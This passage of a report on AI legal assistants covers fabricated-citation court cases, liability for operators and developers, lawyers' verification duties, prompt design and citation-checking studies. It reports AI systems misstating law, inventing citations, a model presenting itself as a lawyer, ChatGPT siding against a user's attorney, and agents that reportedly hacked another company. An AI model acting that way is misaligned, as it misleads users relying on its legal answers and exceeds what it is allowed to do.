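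Such cases are now routine. Vaquill's October 2026 count of the database includes 1,492 entries from the United States, of which 885 involve self-represented people and 587 involve lawyers. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classifies 64% of a British collection as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers. Employment tribunals, which hear disputes like the rejected applicant's discrimination claim, are the most common setting, at 24%. Lee's article opens with a quotation urging "extreme caution" towards authorities cited by people without a lawyer. Even those who have checked their citations properly may now face this suspicion.

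### What court records cannot show

These records include only errors that somebody caught and a court wrote about. Nobody knows how many people used AI for their filings and got the law right, so the error rate is unknown. Comparisons between groups are also unreliable, because they depend on how many filings each group made with AI. If American lawyers and self-represented people made equally many, self-represented people would appear in the database about 1.5 times as often per filing (885 ÷ 587). If lawyers made nine times as many, the ratio would be about 14. Lee warns against using the British figures to compare the two groups for much the same reason.

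Charlotin concludes from the same data that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". That may be true of invented citations in court filings, given how many filings there are. But the number of cases can't be used as an error rate for legal assistants, especially for advice that never reaches a court.

Totals also depend on what the collector includes. Lee's collection, which counts suspected and disputed incidents since early 2025, reached 100 entries in October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

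Sometimes it isn't clear whether AI was involved. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer couldn't explain them but denied using generative AI for that section of the brief, and the court didn't determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that another tracker still listed the case as an AI incident.

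The most serious gap for an operator is that the records almost never include the prompt. They usually don't identify the product either. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and some 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. The record of an English assault case is a rare one that does include a prompt. A police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement, but this was a user's request for a draft rather than an operator's standing instruction.

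Nobody can use these cases to show that an instruction to cite the exact item, or to sound authoritative, caused an error. A fake citation in a brief could come from such an instruction, from the lawyer's own request for more authorities, or from a model that would have invented it anyway. Controlled comparisons such as Naboulsi's are much better evidence of whether these instructions cause errors, even though they use artificial questions.

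### Who can check, and who can't

Lawyers have the training and the sources to check a citation, and a professional duty to do so. The court cases show that some don't, but they could usually find the errors if they checked. In litigation, their opponent also has a strong incentive to look for errors.

People without a lawyer can do part of this. The GDPR is free online, so the rejected applicant could read Article 17(3)(b) and see that it isn't about legal claims. Hicks's employer, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for checking citations against American court records. The applicant would find it much harder to notice what the answer leaves out, such as a shorter deadline in a collective agreement, or to judge whether year-old interview notes are still necessary for the company's defence.

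These users can't always see a lawyer instead. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), argues that it is "no wonder" people depend on cheap AI tools in a country where most can't afford representation. They may have to choose between the assistant's answer and no advice at all. A mostly correct answer could still help them, but they are also the readers least able to find the part that is wrong.

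Mistakes made outside court are rarely recorded. Suppose the assistant flatly tells a job applicant that they have three months to claim discrimination in Germany, when the general rule is two. The applicant writes to the company after ten weeks, and the company replies that the claim is too late. The company's lawyer has no reason to ask where the wrong deadline came from, and no judge sees the letter.

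An answer that wrongly discourages someone is even harder to detect. If the assistant says "The company does not have to delete your file", the applicant may drop the request. That leaves no letter for anyone to check, and the applicant may never learn that the company should have deleted most of the file.

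## Who is responsible for automated legal advice

An applicant who drops a good deletion request because of an assistant's wrong answer could blame the operator, the developer that trained the model, or a lawyer who passed the answer on. The law treats each of them differently. Responsibility also depends largely on whether the assistant gave legal information or legal advice.

### Legal information and legal advice

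Legal information describes the law, while legal advice applies it to one person's situation and tells them where they stand or what to do. Anyone may publish legal information, as textbook authors do. Many legal systems reserve at least some advice for licensed lawyers and treat it as unauthorised practice of law when anyone else gives it. England and Wales reserve only certain activities, such as conducting litigation.

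The usual reason for the restriction is to protect clients. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, quotes an Illinois decision from 1841 that limited who could represent a litigant "for his protection against the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

New York and German law both distinguish general legal guidance from advice on a particular person's case. In the 1960s Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, sold a bestselling book of forms and instructions called *How to Avoid Probate!* New York's highest court ruled in 1967 that this was not practising law, because Dacey gave general advice on common problems and did not advise a particular person about theirs. A German statute defines a legal service as any activity in another person's specific affairs that requires a legal examination of the individual case. In 2021 Germany's Federal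 Court of Justice allowed a publisher's contract generator, which assembled documents from a customer's answers to fixed questions. The publisher had written the text for typical situations, not for any actual customer. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a language model that reads the applicant's rejection letter.

| Sentence in the applicant's answer | Closer to |
|---|---|
| "A company may keep data it needs for legal claims (Article 17(3)(e) GDPR)." | Information |
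| "In Germany, rejected applicants generally have two months to claim discrimination in writing." | Information |
| "You received the rejection on 14 November, so your time runs out on 14 January." | Advice, although it is mostly arithmetic |
| "The company does not have to delete your file." | Advice |

An authoritative tone doesn't by itself turn information into advice. "The company probably doesn't have to delete your file" is hedged, but it is still a conclusion about the applicant's file. An instruction to lead with a firm conclusion matters because the model will then tend to apply the rule itself, when it might otherwise have stated the rule and left the applicant to apply it. This is difficult for operators because the sentences closest to advice are also the ones the applicant most needs.

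### What the law asks of operators

The best-known American action against an operator concerned its advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought it against DoNotPay, a company that sold a subscription service for generating legal documents. According to the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company called the service "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised "ironclad" demand letters. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had hired no attorneys to check its accuracy.

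DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from advertising that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The FTC told public commenters that any claim about legal services now needs "competent and reliable evidence".

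The order binds only DoNotPay, and no court ruled on the allegations because the company settled. The order also concerns what the company told its customers, not whether it practised law without a licence. Still, the prompt "You are a senior data protection lawyer" could lead an assistant to introduce itself as one, and the FTC could plausibly treat that as a similar claim made inside the product. This is a realistic worry because GPT-4o introduced itself as a lawyer in a few of its answers for Schneiders and colleagues.

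#### A company's own chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that he could fly at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline didn't allow applications after travel, and a page that the chatbot linked to stated the correct rule.

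Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read that page, and that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal called the second argument "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on and is harmed by.

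The decision doesn't bind other courts. The airline was also describing its own fares, whereas a legal assistant describes public law that the user could look up. An operator might use that difference in its defence, but the opposite argument seems at least as good, since people pay for a legal product so that they can rely on it. The applicant would have more trouble proving a loss than Moffatt, who could point to the difference between two fares, because it is hard to put a money value on the company's failure to delete a file.

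#### The New York bill

New York Senate Bill S7263, which is not law, would deal directly with chatbots that pose as lawyers, doctors and other licensed professionals. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate amended the bill on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, but there had been no vote by September. Unless both houses pass it before the legislative session ends this month, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

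The original bill was much broader. It would have banned any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it, as quoted by the law firm Dechert. Users could have sued for their losses. *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) argues that courts would have had to guess where lawful information ended.

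The amended version of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) is narrower. It would bar operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious lawyer in a way that would break the licensing rules if a person did it. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day, but users could no longer sue under the bill. It exempts developers that license their technology to an operator, and any operator whose safeguards a user deliberately bypassed.

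Nobody knows how a court would apply this to a system prompt. A persona line that users never see may not count as impersonation if the answers don't mention it. If they do mention it, an operator who wrote the line would struggle to show that it didn't know. The amendment also doesn't fully answer the critic's objection, because a court would still have to decide what counts as practising law.

#### Japan and South Korea

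Article 72 of Japan's Attorney Act prohibits non-lawyers from handling legal cases, including giving expert opinions on them, as a business for reward. The penalty is up to two years in prison or a fine of up to three million yen. In August 2023 the Ministry of Justice published guidance on how the article applies to AI services for drafting and reviewing contracts. A service breaks the law only if the operator is paid, the matter is a legal case, and the output amounts to a legal service such as an opinion.

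Under the guidance, the ban usually does not cover checking an ordinary business contract when there is no dispute. A service for lawyers is also normally acceptable if they review and correct the output themselves. Neither applies to an operator who charges the rejected applicant for an opinion on a live dispute. The guidance covers only contract services, and the courts make the final decision.

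In South Korea, non-lawyers face a similar criminal ban, and the bar can also discipline lawyers who offer the public a chatbot. The law firm Daeryuk Aju launched a free one in March 2024. The Korean Bar Association began disciplinary proceedings, and the firm suspended the service that October. The association's penalties can be overturned, however. In September 2023 the Justice Ministry cancelled those against 123 lawyers for using LawTalk, a website that connects lawyers with clients. A Korean firm whose chatbot has a careful system prompt and excellent citations could still face discipline, because the association objects to a chatbot answering the public.

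### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

The main test of a developer's responsibility is a lawsuit in which the insurer Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence and interfering with a contract. The case was still pending in a federal court in Chicago on 9 October 2026.

In Nippon's account, as Kalish summarises it, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later her attorney told her that the release she had signed prevented her from reopening it. She uploaded his messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT answered that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and, with ChatGPT's help, made more than 60 filings in two lawsuits, including one with a fabricated citation. According to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

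In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that widens access to justice, and argues that software which predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the tool and is responsible for it. Nippon also quotes OpenAI's description of its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, from a report on an incident in which they hacked another company.

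Kalish thinks OpenAI "wants to have its cake and eat it too" because it promotes the model as useful for legal work while describing it as just a word predictor. The two positions seem compatible, since a book of legal forms is useful and intends nothing. The stronger objection is that the licensing claim depends on what OpenAI provided, so arguments about the software's intent don't answer it. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* identifies the central question as whether suggesting a legal strategy and generating court documents amount to practising law.

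The case may not answer the question for everyone. Nippon relied on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals, although the state's later 1917 law against corporations providing legal services looks like the obvious choice. The judge could therefore dismiss the licensing claim on grounds that would not protect OpenAI from a better-drafted complaint. And because Nippon is the user's opponent, a win for Nippon won't settle whether someone like Dela Torre could recover money for bad advice.

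A victory for OpenAI might not help operators much either. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, and OpenAI's usage policies restrict tailored legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement, whereas an operator who sells a legal product has chosen to focus on law. The operator's system prompt is also written evidence of what it wanted the model to do, and an opponent in a lawsuit could request it.

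### What lawyers must verify

Lawyers have the clearest duties. In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) explained in Formal Opinion 512 how its model rules of conduct apply to generative AI. Lawyers may use it, but they remain responsible for the work, and how much they need to check depends on the tool and the task. Under the opinion, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts could rely on its summaries of the rest without reading every page, but lawyers have to check the citations in court papers. The opinion is advisory, because each state sets its own binding rules.

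California's governor signed SB 574 in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), the law prohibits attorneys from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. It also bars court papers from containing any citation that a responsible attorney "has not personally verified". Earlier drafts used the phrase "personally read and verified". Removing "read" makes it less clear whether a lawyer may rely on software to confirm a citation, and no court has interpreted the wording yet.

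According to the law firm Holland & Knight's analysis in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026), verification may mean confirming that an authority exists, remains good law and supports the claim. The duty covers every citation, including those from a colleague or an old brief. ComplexDiscovery points out that the citation rule is in a section of California's procedural code that already has its own sanctions procedure.

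This weakens one argument for uncertainty statements. If an assistant flags three of forty citations, a California lawyer about to file still has to check all forty, so the flags only show where to start. Pinpoint citations become more valuable because they speed up all forty checks.

The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would separately require a lawyer to ensure before filing that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". Lawyers would also have to verify authorities they cite to clients and other parties, so the duty would cover a letter to the company about the applicant's file. The amendments are still proposals. Two rounds of public comment closed in May and August 2026, and the State Bar is taking comments again until 12 January 2027.

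The Texas Supreme Court gave preliminary approval to a similar rule on 26 June 2026, and Demir still described it as a proposal that autumn. Anyone signing a court paper would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The rule would cover people without a lawyer, who sign their own papers, whereas California's new citation rule mentions only attorneys. Self-represented people account for most of the American cases in Charlotin's database, so the Texas wording covers more of the problem. But each signer would promise less, because a real case cited for the wrong point may not count as fabricated.

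Other bars are taking similar positions. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include a guideline on verifying AI-assisted work. In December, Robert (2026) reported in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* on a draft opinion under which AI agents should never negotiate claims or do other work that calls for an attorney's own judgment. None of these rules excuses a lawyer because a product sounded certain or left out a warning.

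### Does a disclaimer change who is liable?

Leaving out a disclaimer can increase an operator's liability, though a disclaimer rarely removes it entirely. The details depend heavily on the jurisdiction, as Texas and British Columbia show.

| | Texas | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Does leaving it out increase liability? | Yes, for unlicensed practice, because the operator loses a statutory exemption | Possibly, because the operator loses an argument that the user should not have relied on the answer |
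| Does including it remove liability? | Perhaps for unlicensed practice, but not for other claims | Sometimes, if it is clear enough to make reliance unreasonable |
| What no court appears to have decided | Whether the exemption covers a chatbot that answers questions about a user's own facts | Whether a general notice about AI errors is clear enough |

Texas is unusual in giving disclaimers a defined legal effect. In 1999 a federal judge held that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, amounted to practising law without a licence. The legislature responded within months. Under section 81.101(c) of the Texas Government Code, selling books, forms, software or similar products is not the practice of law if the products "clearly and conspicuously state" that they are no substitute for an attorney's advice. An appeals court then set the judge's ruling aside.

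An operator in Texas that drops the notice has not necessarily broken the law, because its product might not amount to practising law anyway, but it has given up an easy defence. With the notice, it can argue that the exemption covers an assistant like any other software. An opponent would reply that the legislators of 1999 had form-filling programs in mind, and that a model that tells an applicant what to do about a dispute acts more like a lawyer than a form does. Both readings are reasonable. The exemption also covers only the licensing question. A customer could still complain of deceptive advertising, and a small-print notice would be a weak defence if the product is advertised as a lawyer.

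In British Columbia, a user who received a wrong answer would probably claim negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did. The user must have relied on the statement reasonably, so a disclaimer can help the operator. The leading authority is *Hedley Byrne v. Heller*, an English case from 1963 that Canadian courts follow in principle. In that case, a bank gave a careless credit reference but escaped liability because it had headed the reference "without responsibility".

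Air Canada had no notice that clear, only a link to the correct rule, and it was still held liable. "AI can make mistakes" falls somewhere between the two, since it warns about the product without disclaiming responsibility for the answer. The rest of the system prompt could also count against the operator. If an assistant states its conclusion flatly, cites the exact provision of the GDPR and discourages the user from seeing a lawyer, a court may find that the user reasonably relied on the answer despite a notice at the bottom of the screen.

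The New York bill would require operators to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, in type at least as large as the largest other text on the website. Giving this notice would not protect operators from liability for impersonation.

In Texas, at least, an operator can probably keep "Do not add disclaimers" in the system prompt. The statute requires the product to carry the statement, so a prominent notice on the screen may be enough even if the model never repeats it. "This is not legal advice" doesn't quite match the statute, but Texas Bar Practice's sample notice that the chatbot does not replace a qualified attorney comes close.

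Removing the other cautions from the applicant's answer is riskier for the operator than removing the disclaimer. A disclaimer only helps the operator argue that the user should not have relied on a false statement. "In Germany, you generally have two months" is true, so there is little basis for a misrepresentation claim. If a broad ban on disclaimers leads the model to shorten it to "You have two months", an applicant in a country with a shorter deadline could sue over a false statement.

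## How to write and check instructions for pinpoint citation

A broad ban on disclaimers can turn a true sentence into a false one, but an operator can fix that by rewriting the system prompt. The three lines behind the rejected applicant's first answer demanded authority, an exact provision for every statement, and no disclaimers or referrals. This version keeps the directness and still leaves out the general disclaimer:

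> You answer questions about European data protection law. Start with the conclusion and state settled points without hedging. If a point is arguable, say so and say what it depends on. Cite a provision for each legal rule, using the most specific level you can see in the supplied text (point, then paragraph, then article). If the text is missing or cut off, search for the rest. If that fails, cite the article alone and say what you could not confirm. State the country and date your answer assumes, and ask for either if you need it. If the question rests on a mistake about the law, correct it first. Leave out general notices such as "this is not legal advice", but keep doubts about particular claims. Suggest a lawyer only when you can give a reason or a deadline.

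The prompt no longer calls the model a "senior data protection lawyer" because a persona adds little knowledge and may lead the model to introduce itself as a lawyer. The last paragraph defines the banned notices by example, so the model is less likely to delete a deadline or a statement of doubt along with them.

Suppose retrieval again cuts off Article 17 after paragraph 1 and a second search fails. The applicant in Germany should then get something like this:

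> The company may keep only what it needs to defend against a discrimination claim (Article 17 GDPR; my copy ends after paragraph 1, so I could not confirm the exact provision). In Germany, as of 5 December 2026, you generally have two months from the rejection to make that claim in writing (§ 15 Abs. 4 Satz 1 AGG). If you might make a claim, I suggest seeing an employment lawyer before 14 January.

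Nobody has tested this exact prompt, so it is a draft for an operator to try out.

### How fine should a citation be?

If a wrong citation does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should give a citation only when it is more than 83% likely to be right. It can apply this test at each level of detail and stop at the last level that passes.

Suppose the model has no text for the exception and these invented chances of being right:

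| Citation | Chance that all of it is right | Above 83%? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17 | 95% | Yes |
| Article 17(3) | 85% | Yes |
| Article 17(3)(e) | 60% | No |

The assistant should cite Article 17(3) without specifying a point within it. Over 100 such citations, stopping at the paragraph produces 15 errors, while adding the point produces 40. But the reader then has to look through five points to find the right one, which takes perhaps half a minute.

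The threshold shows which citations are worth giving at all, but not which of them is best. If every right citation were worth the same, the bare article would win, with an expected score of 0.70 against 0.10 for the paragraph. Lawyers want the paragraph because it saves them reading the whole article. If a right article is worth 1, a right paragraph 2 and a right point 3, and any error still costs 5, the scores are:

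- Article: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70
- Paragraph: 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.95
- Point: 0.60 × 3 − 0.40 × 5 = −0.20

Citing the paragraph is now the better choice. An operator whose users care little about the difference between an article and a paragraph should let the model cite only the article.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that models won't reliably follow a prompt rule such as "cite the point only if you are at least 83% sure", although both used short factual questions rather than legal citations.

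In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to use the prompt alone to get models to abstain on questions they would otherwise get wrong. The prompt tells the model that a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" +0.4. It also asks the model to state its confidence and gives it five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". Models that abstained still had to give their best guess, so the researchers could check whether the withheld answers were mostly wrong.

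The main test was PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions, many about obscure facts. These are the results for GPT-5 mini, converted to 100 questions:

| Prompt | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97 | 45 | 52 |
| Permission to answer "I don't know" | 29 | 23 | 6 |
| I-CALM | 56 | 36 | 20 |

The abstentions in I-CALM replaced 32 wrong answers and 9 right ones. Among the answers given, the share that were false fell from 53% to 36%.

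Zong and colleagues regard the plain permission as too blunt, and for some models it clearly is. It made Llama 3 8B answer only 0.2% of the questions. But GPT-5 mini scores higher with the plain permission than with I-CALM under I-CALM's own scoring, at about 45 points per 100 questions against 34. The plain permission compares even better if a wrong answer loses five times as many points as a right one earns. An operator who builds on a cheap model should try the plain permission first and check how often the model still answers.

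The announced scores seem to work as a general nudge, and the model doesn't calculate with them. With +0.4 for abstaining, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 70%. With +0.8, the threshold is 90%. GPT-5 mini should therefore have answered far fewer questions under the second scheme, but it answered slightly more, about 60% compared with 56%. In a version without the five principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 left the share of false answers at about 42%.

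Asking for a confidence figure did matter, because GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions without that request. But the figures can be inaccurate, particularly in law. On 1,101 multiple-choice law questions, the older GPT-4o mini was wrong 61% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 44 to 47 points, compared with about 13 points in biology.

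#### A threshold inside or outside the prompt

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow a prompt telling them to abstain if their chance of being right is below a stated figure. The main experiment used four families of small open models, each at three stages of training.

At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one point with that line and by 5.5 points without it. One model gave inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, for example declining at a low threshold and then answering at a higher one.

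The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was right, so poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. A high abstention rate isn't evidence that a model is following the rule, because the model may only be responding to the words "I abstain".

Larger models may do better. Moon describes a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than a model that never answers.

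Software can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the model's reply into a realistic probability. Moon released the answer only if that probability was high enough.

| Threshold | Share of questions answered | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

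This method responds correctly to the threshold only if the test questions resemble the real ones. When Moon set up the conversion on one trivia collection and applied it to a harder one, the method did worse at a 75% threshold than never answering. An operator who tests an assistant on the GDPR shouldn't reuse the resulting probabilities for Thai social security law.

An operator could do something similar for citations by level. If a test of 200 citations finds 190 with the right article, 170 right down to the paragraph and 120 right down to the point, the chances are 95%, 85% and 60%, as in the example above. Software could then shorten every citation to the paragraph unless it has found the point in the retrieved text. These figures average over citations made with and without retrieved text, so it would be better to measure the two groups separately.

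The rewritten prompt avoids percentages for this reason. The model may still fail to follow the instruction to give "the point if you can see it", but a program can check afterwards whether the point was in the text.

### Giving the model the right text

A rule based on the supplied text works only as well as the retrieval that supplies it. The best-known evaluation of commercial products is now old. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal queries to three research tools between March and May 2024 and scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

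Hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33%, although some vendors had advertised that retrieval avoided hallucinations. Westlaw's tool had the highest rate. In one answer, it cited a nonexistent paragraph of Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure stating that certain filing deadlines limit the court's power to hear a case. That claim is probably wrong too. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for mistakes and gave users more to check.

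GPT-4, without retrieval, hallucinated more than any of the legal tools. But to make its answers comparable with theirs, the researchers had told it to cite case law and "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary". The prompt, as well as the missing retrieval, may therefore have contributed to the gap.

Magesh and colleagues explain why retrieval is difficult in law. Search software mostly looks for similar wording, so it can return a passage that matches the question but comes from the wrong country or year. A general rule may also be much more common in the model's training data than its exception, so the model may follow the rule even when the exception is in the text it was given. Lexis+ AI, for example, described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as current law and cited a case in which the state's Supreme Court had struck it down.

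#### Eight systems on the GDPR

A more recent study covers the statute in the applicant's case. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, analysed answers to 149 questions on the GDPR in English and 168 on Luxembourg's civil code in French. They compared four models, each with two kinds of search. One matches keywords, and the other matches meaning. They split every answer into separate claims and counted the answers with at least one claim that the evidence didn't support. These are six of the eight systems:

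| Model | Search | GDPR | Civil code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Keywords | 20% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | Meaning | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | Keywords | 31% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | Meaning | 20% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Keywords | 30% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meaning | 48% | 32% |

GPT-5 did better with keyword search and GPT-4 with search by meaning, so an operator has to test the combination of model and search method it plans to sell.

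Error rates are higher for whole answers than for single claims. GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per GDPR answer, and only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported. If errors were independent, about 24% of its answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.985¹⁸), which is close to the 20% observed. Across the eight systems, most faulty answers had only one unsupported claim. An operator who checks every claim will therefore usually find only one to fix in a faulty answer, but a reader who checks only a few may miss it.

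Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate for claims that the evidence contradicts. For some systems, this rate is higher than the rate for all unsupported claims. That shouldn't be possible if the stricter rate counts a subset of those claims, so the rate for all unsupported claims is safer to use.

Questions with a false premise were especially hard. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't. On a separate set of questions written by a legal expert, GPT-5 with keyword search gave a faulty answer to 31% of the GDPR questions with a false premise, compared with 16% of those on general legal research. The rewritten prompt's line about correcting mistakes is meant to address this problem, but the study didn't vary the prompts, so it can't show whether such a line helps. Its models are also well behind the current ones.

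Models cite much better once they have the right provisions, as the Thai benchmark showed, so several improvements to retrieval are likely to be worth the effort:

- Pass whole articles to the model, since the exception often comes at the end.
- Keep the official numbering next to each paragraph and point. Where a statute leaves its paragraphs unnumbered, as in China, add the numbers in software so that the model doesn't have to count.
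- Search the version in force on the date of the facts, and show that date to the model.
- Mark any passage that the software has shortened, so that the model knows something is missing.

### Checking citations after the answer

Better models reduce the need for checking, but not steadily. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting tasks, modelled on real court filings, to eight generations of ChatGPT released between 2023 and 2025. About 25% of GPT-3.5's case citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These figures include only cases that didn't exist or whose name didn't match the reference, so the true error rates were higher.

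The newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify. Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem will not correct itself as models improve. Given the Thai results, that now looks too pessimistic about invented citations, but it is still a fair warning about how much checking is needed.

They then tested whether AI could do the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from American appeal briefs written before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 statements by language models about what a court had decided. The AI checkers could search the web and the free case-law database CourtListener.

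| Planted or existing error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Both checkers were worst at page references, the case-law equivalent of the item number, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Of the opinions the checkers retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. Statutes mostly don't have this problem because their numbering is part of the published law. A checker should therefore find a wrong point in Article 17(3) GDPR more easily than a wrong page, but Liu and colleagues tested only case law.

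GPT-5 found more errors than Claude Code but raised many more false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong, compared with 76% for Claude Code. In a product with fewer errors than the test, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged passages.

Some false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors. GPT-5 looked for other evidence and flagged 25%. A checker should therefore report "not found" separately from "does not exist". Some apparent false alarms were real mistakes by the original lawyers, such as citing page 67 of a Supreme Court decision instead of page 68.

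#### Asking a second model

Another check is to accept an answer only if a second model agrees. Demir tested this on 5,314 passages from American judgments that each cite a case. The models had to pick from a list the holding, or point of law that the cited case decided. In 1,670 passages the correct choice was "none of these", but general-purpose models often picked a holding anyway.

Gemini 3.8 Flash did best among the general-purpose models. The second model was pplx-decider, one of a new kind that returns a probability for each option instead of text. When the two disagreed, the passage went to a person.

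| | Gemini alone | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary reviews | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 78.0% |

Requiring two models to agree cut wrong citations by half, or 9.0 points, and added about 1% to the cost. Unnecessary reviews, where the right holding was on the list, rose by 9.7 points. The check is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, and a false citation in a court filing easily meets that threshold. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad as a review, the best policy for most pairs of models is to send more than half of all passages to a person.

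In the remaining 9.4% of passages, both models chose the same wrong holding. A second model is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as often happens when models answer from memory. It is better to give the second model the text of the cited provision and ask whether that text supports the claim. Demir also removed the right holding from almost a third of the passages, so the error rates are higher than a normal product's would be.

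#### Which check catches which error

No single check covers all four kinds of wrong citation. For a statute, these three cover most of the ground:

| Error | Look up the number | Check the date | Compare the text with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated: Article 17(4) GDPR | Catches it | No text to check | No text to compare |
| Misattributed: Article 18 GDPR for the right to deletion | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
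| Granularity: Article 17(3)(b) for legal claims | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the checker sees only point (b) |
| Outdated: Directive 95/46/EC for a rejection last month | Misses it if the database keeps old laws | Catches it | May miss it |

The first two checks need only ordinary software and a good database, so they can run on every citation. The third needs a model or a person and should come last.

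To catch granularity errors, the checker should receive only the cited point and the words that introduce it. For a citation to Article 17(3)(b) in support of the exception for legal claims, that means the opening words of paragraph 3 and point (b), neither of which mentions legal claims. If the checker gets all of Article 17, it will find the exception in point (e) and may approve the citation to point (b). Once the checker rejects the citation, the software can search for the right point or shorten the citation to Article 17(3), which is correct.

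None of these checks finds a provision that the answer leaves out. Every citation can pass even if the assistant never mentions a relevant exception. The operator can measure such omissions only in advance, by comparing answers with a list of the provisions a good answer needs.

### Testing the prompt before release

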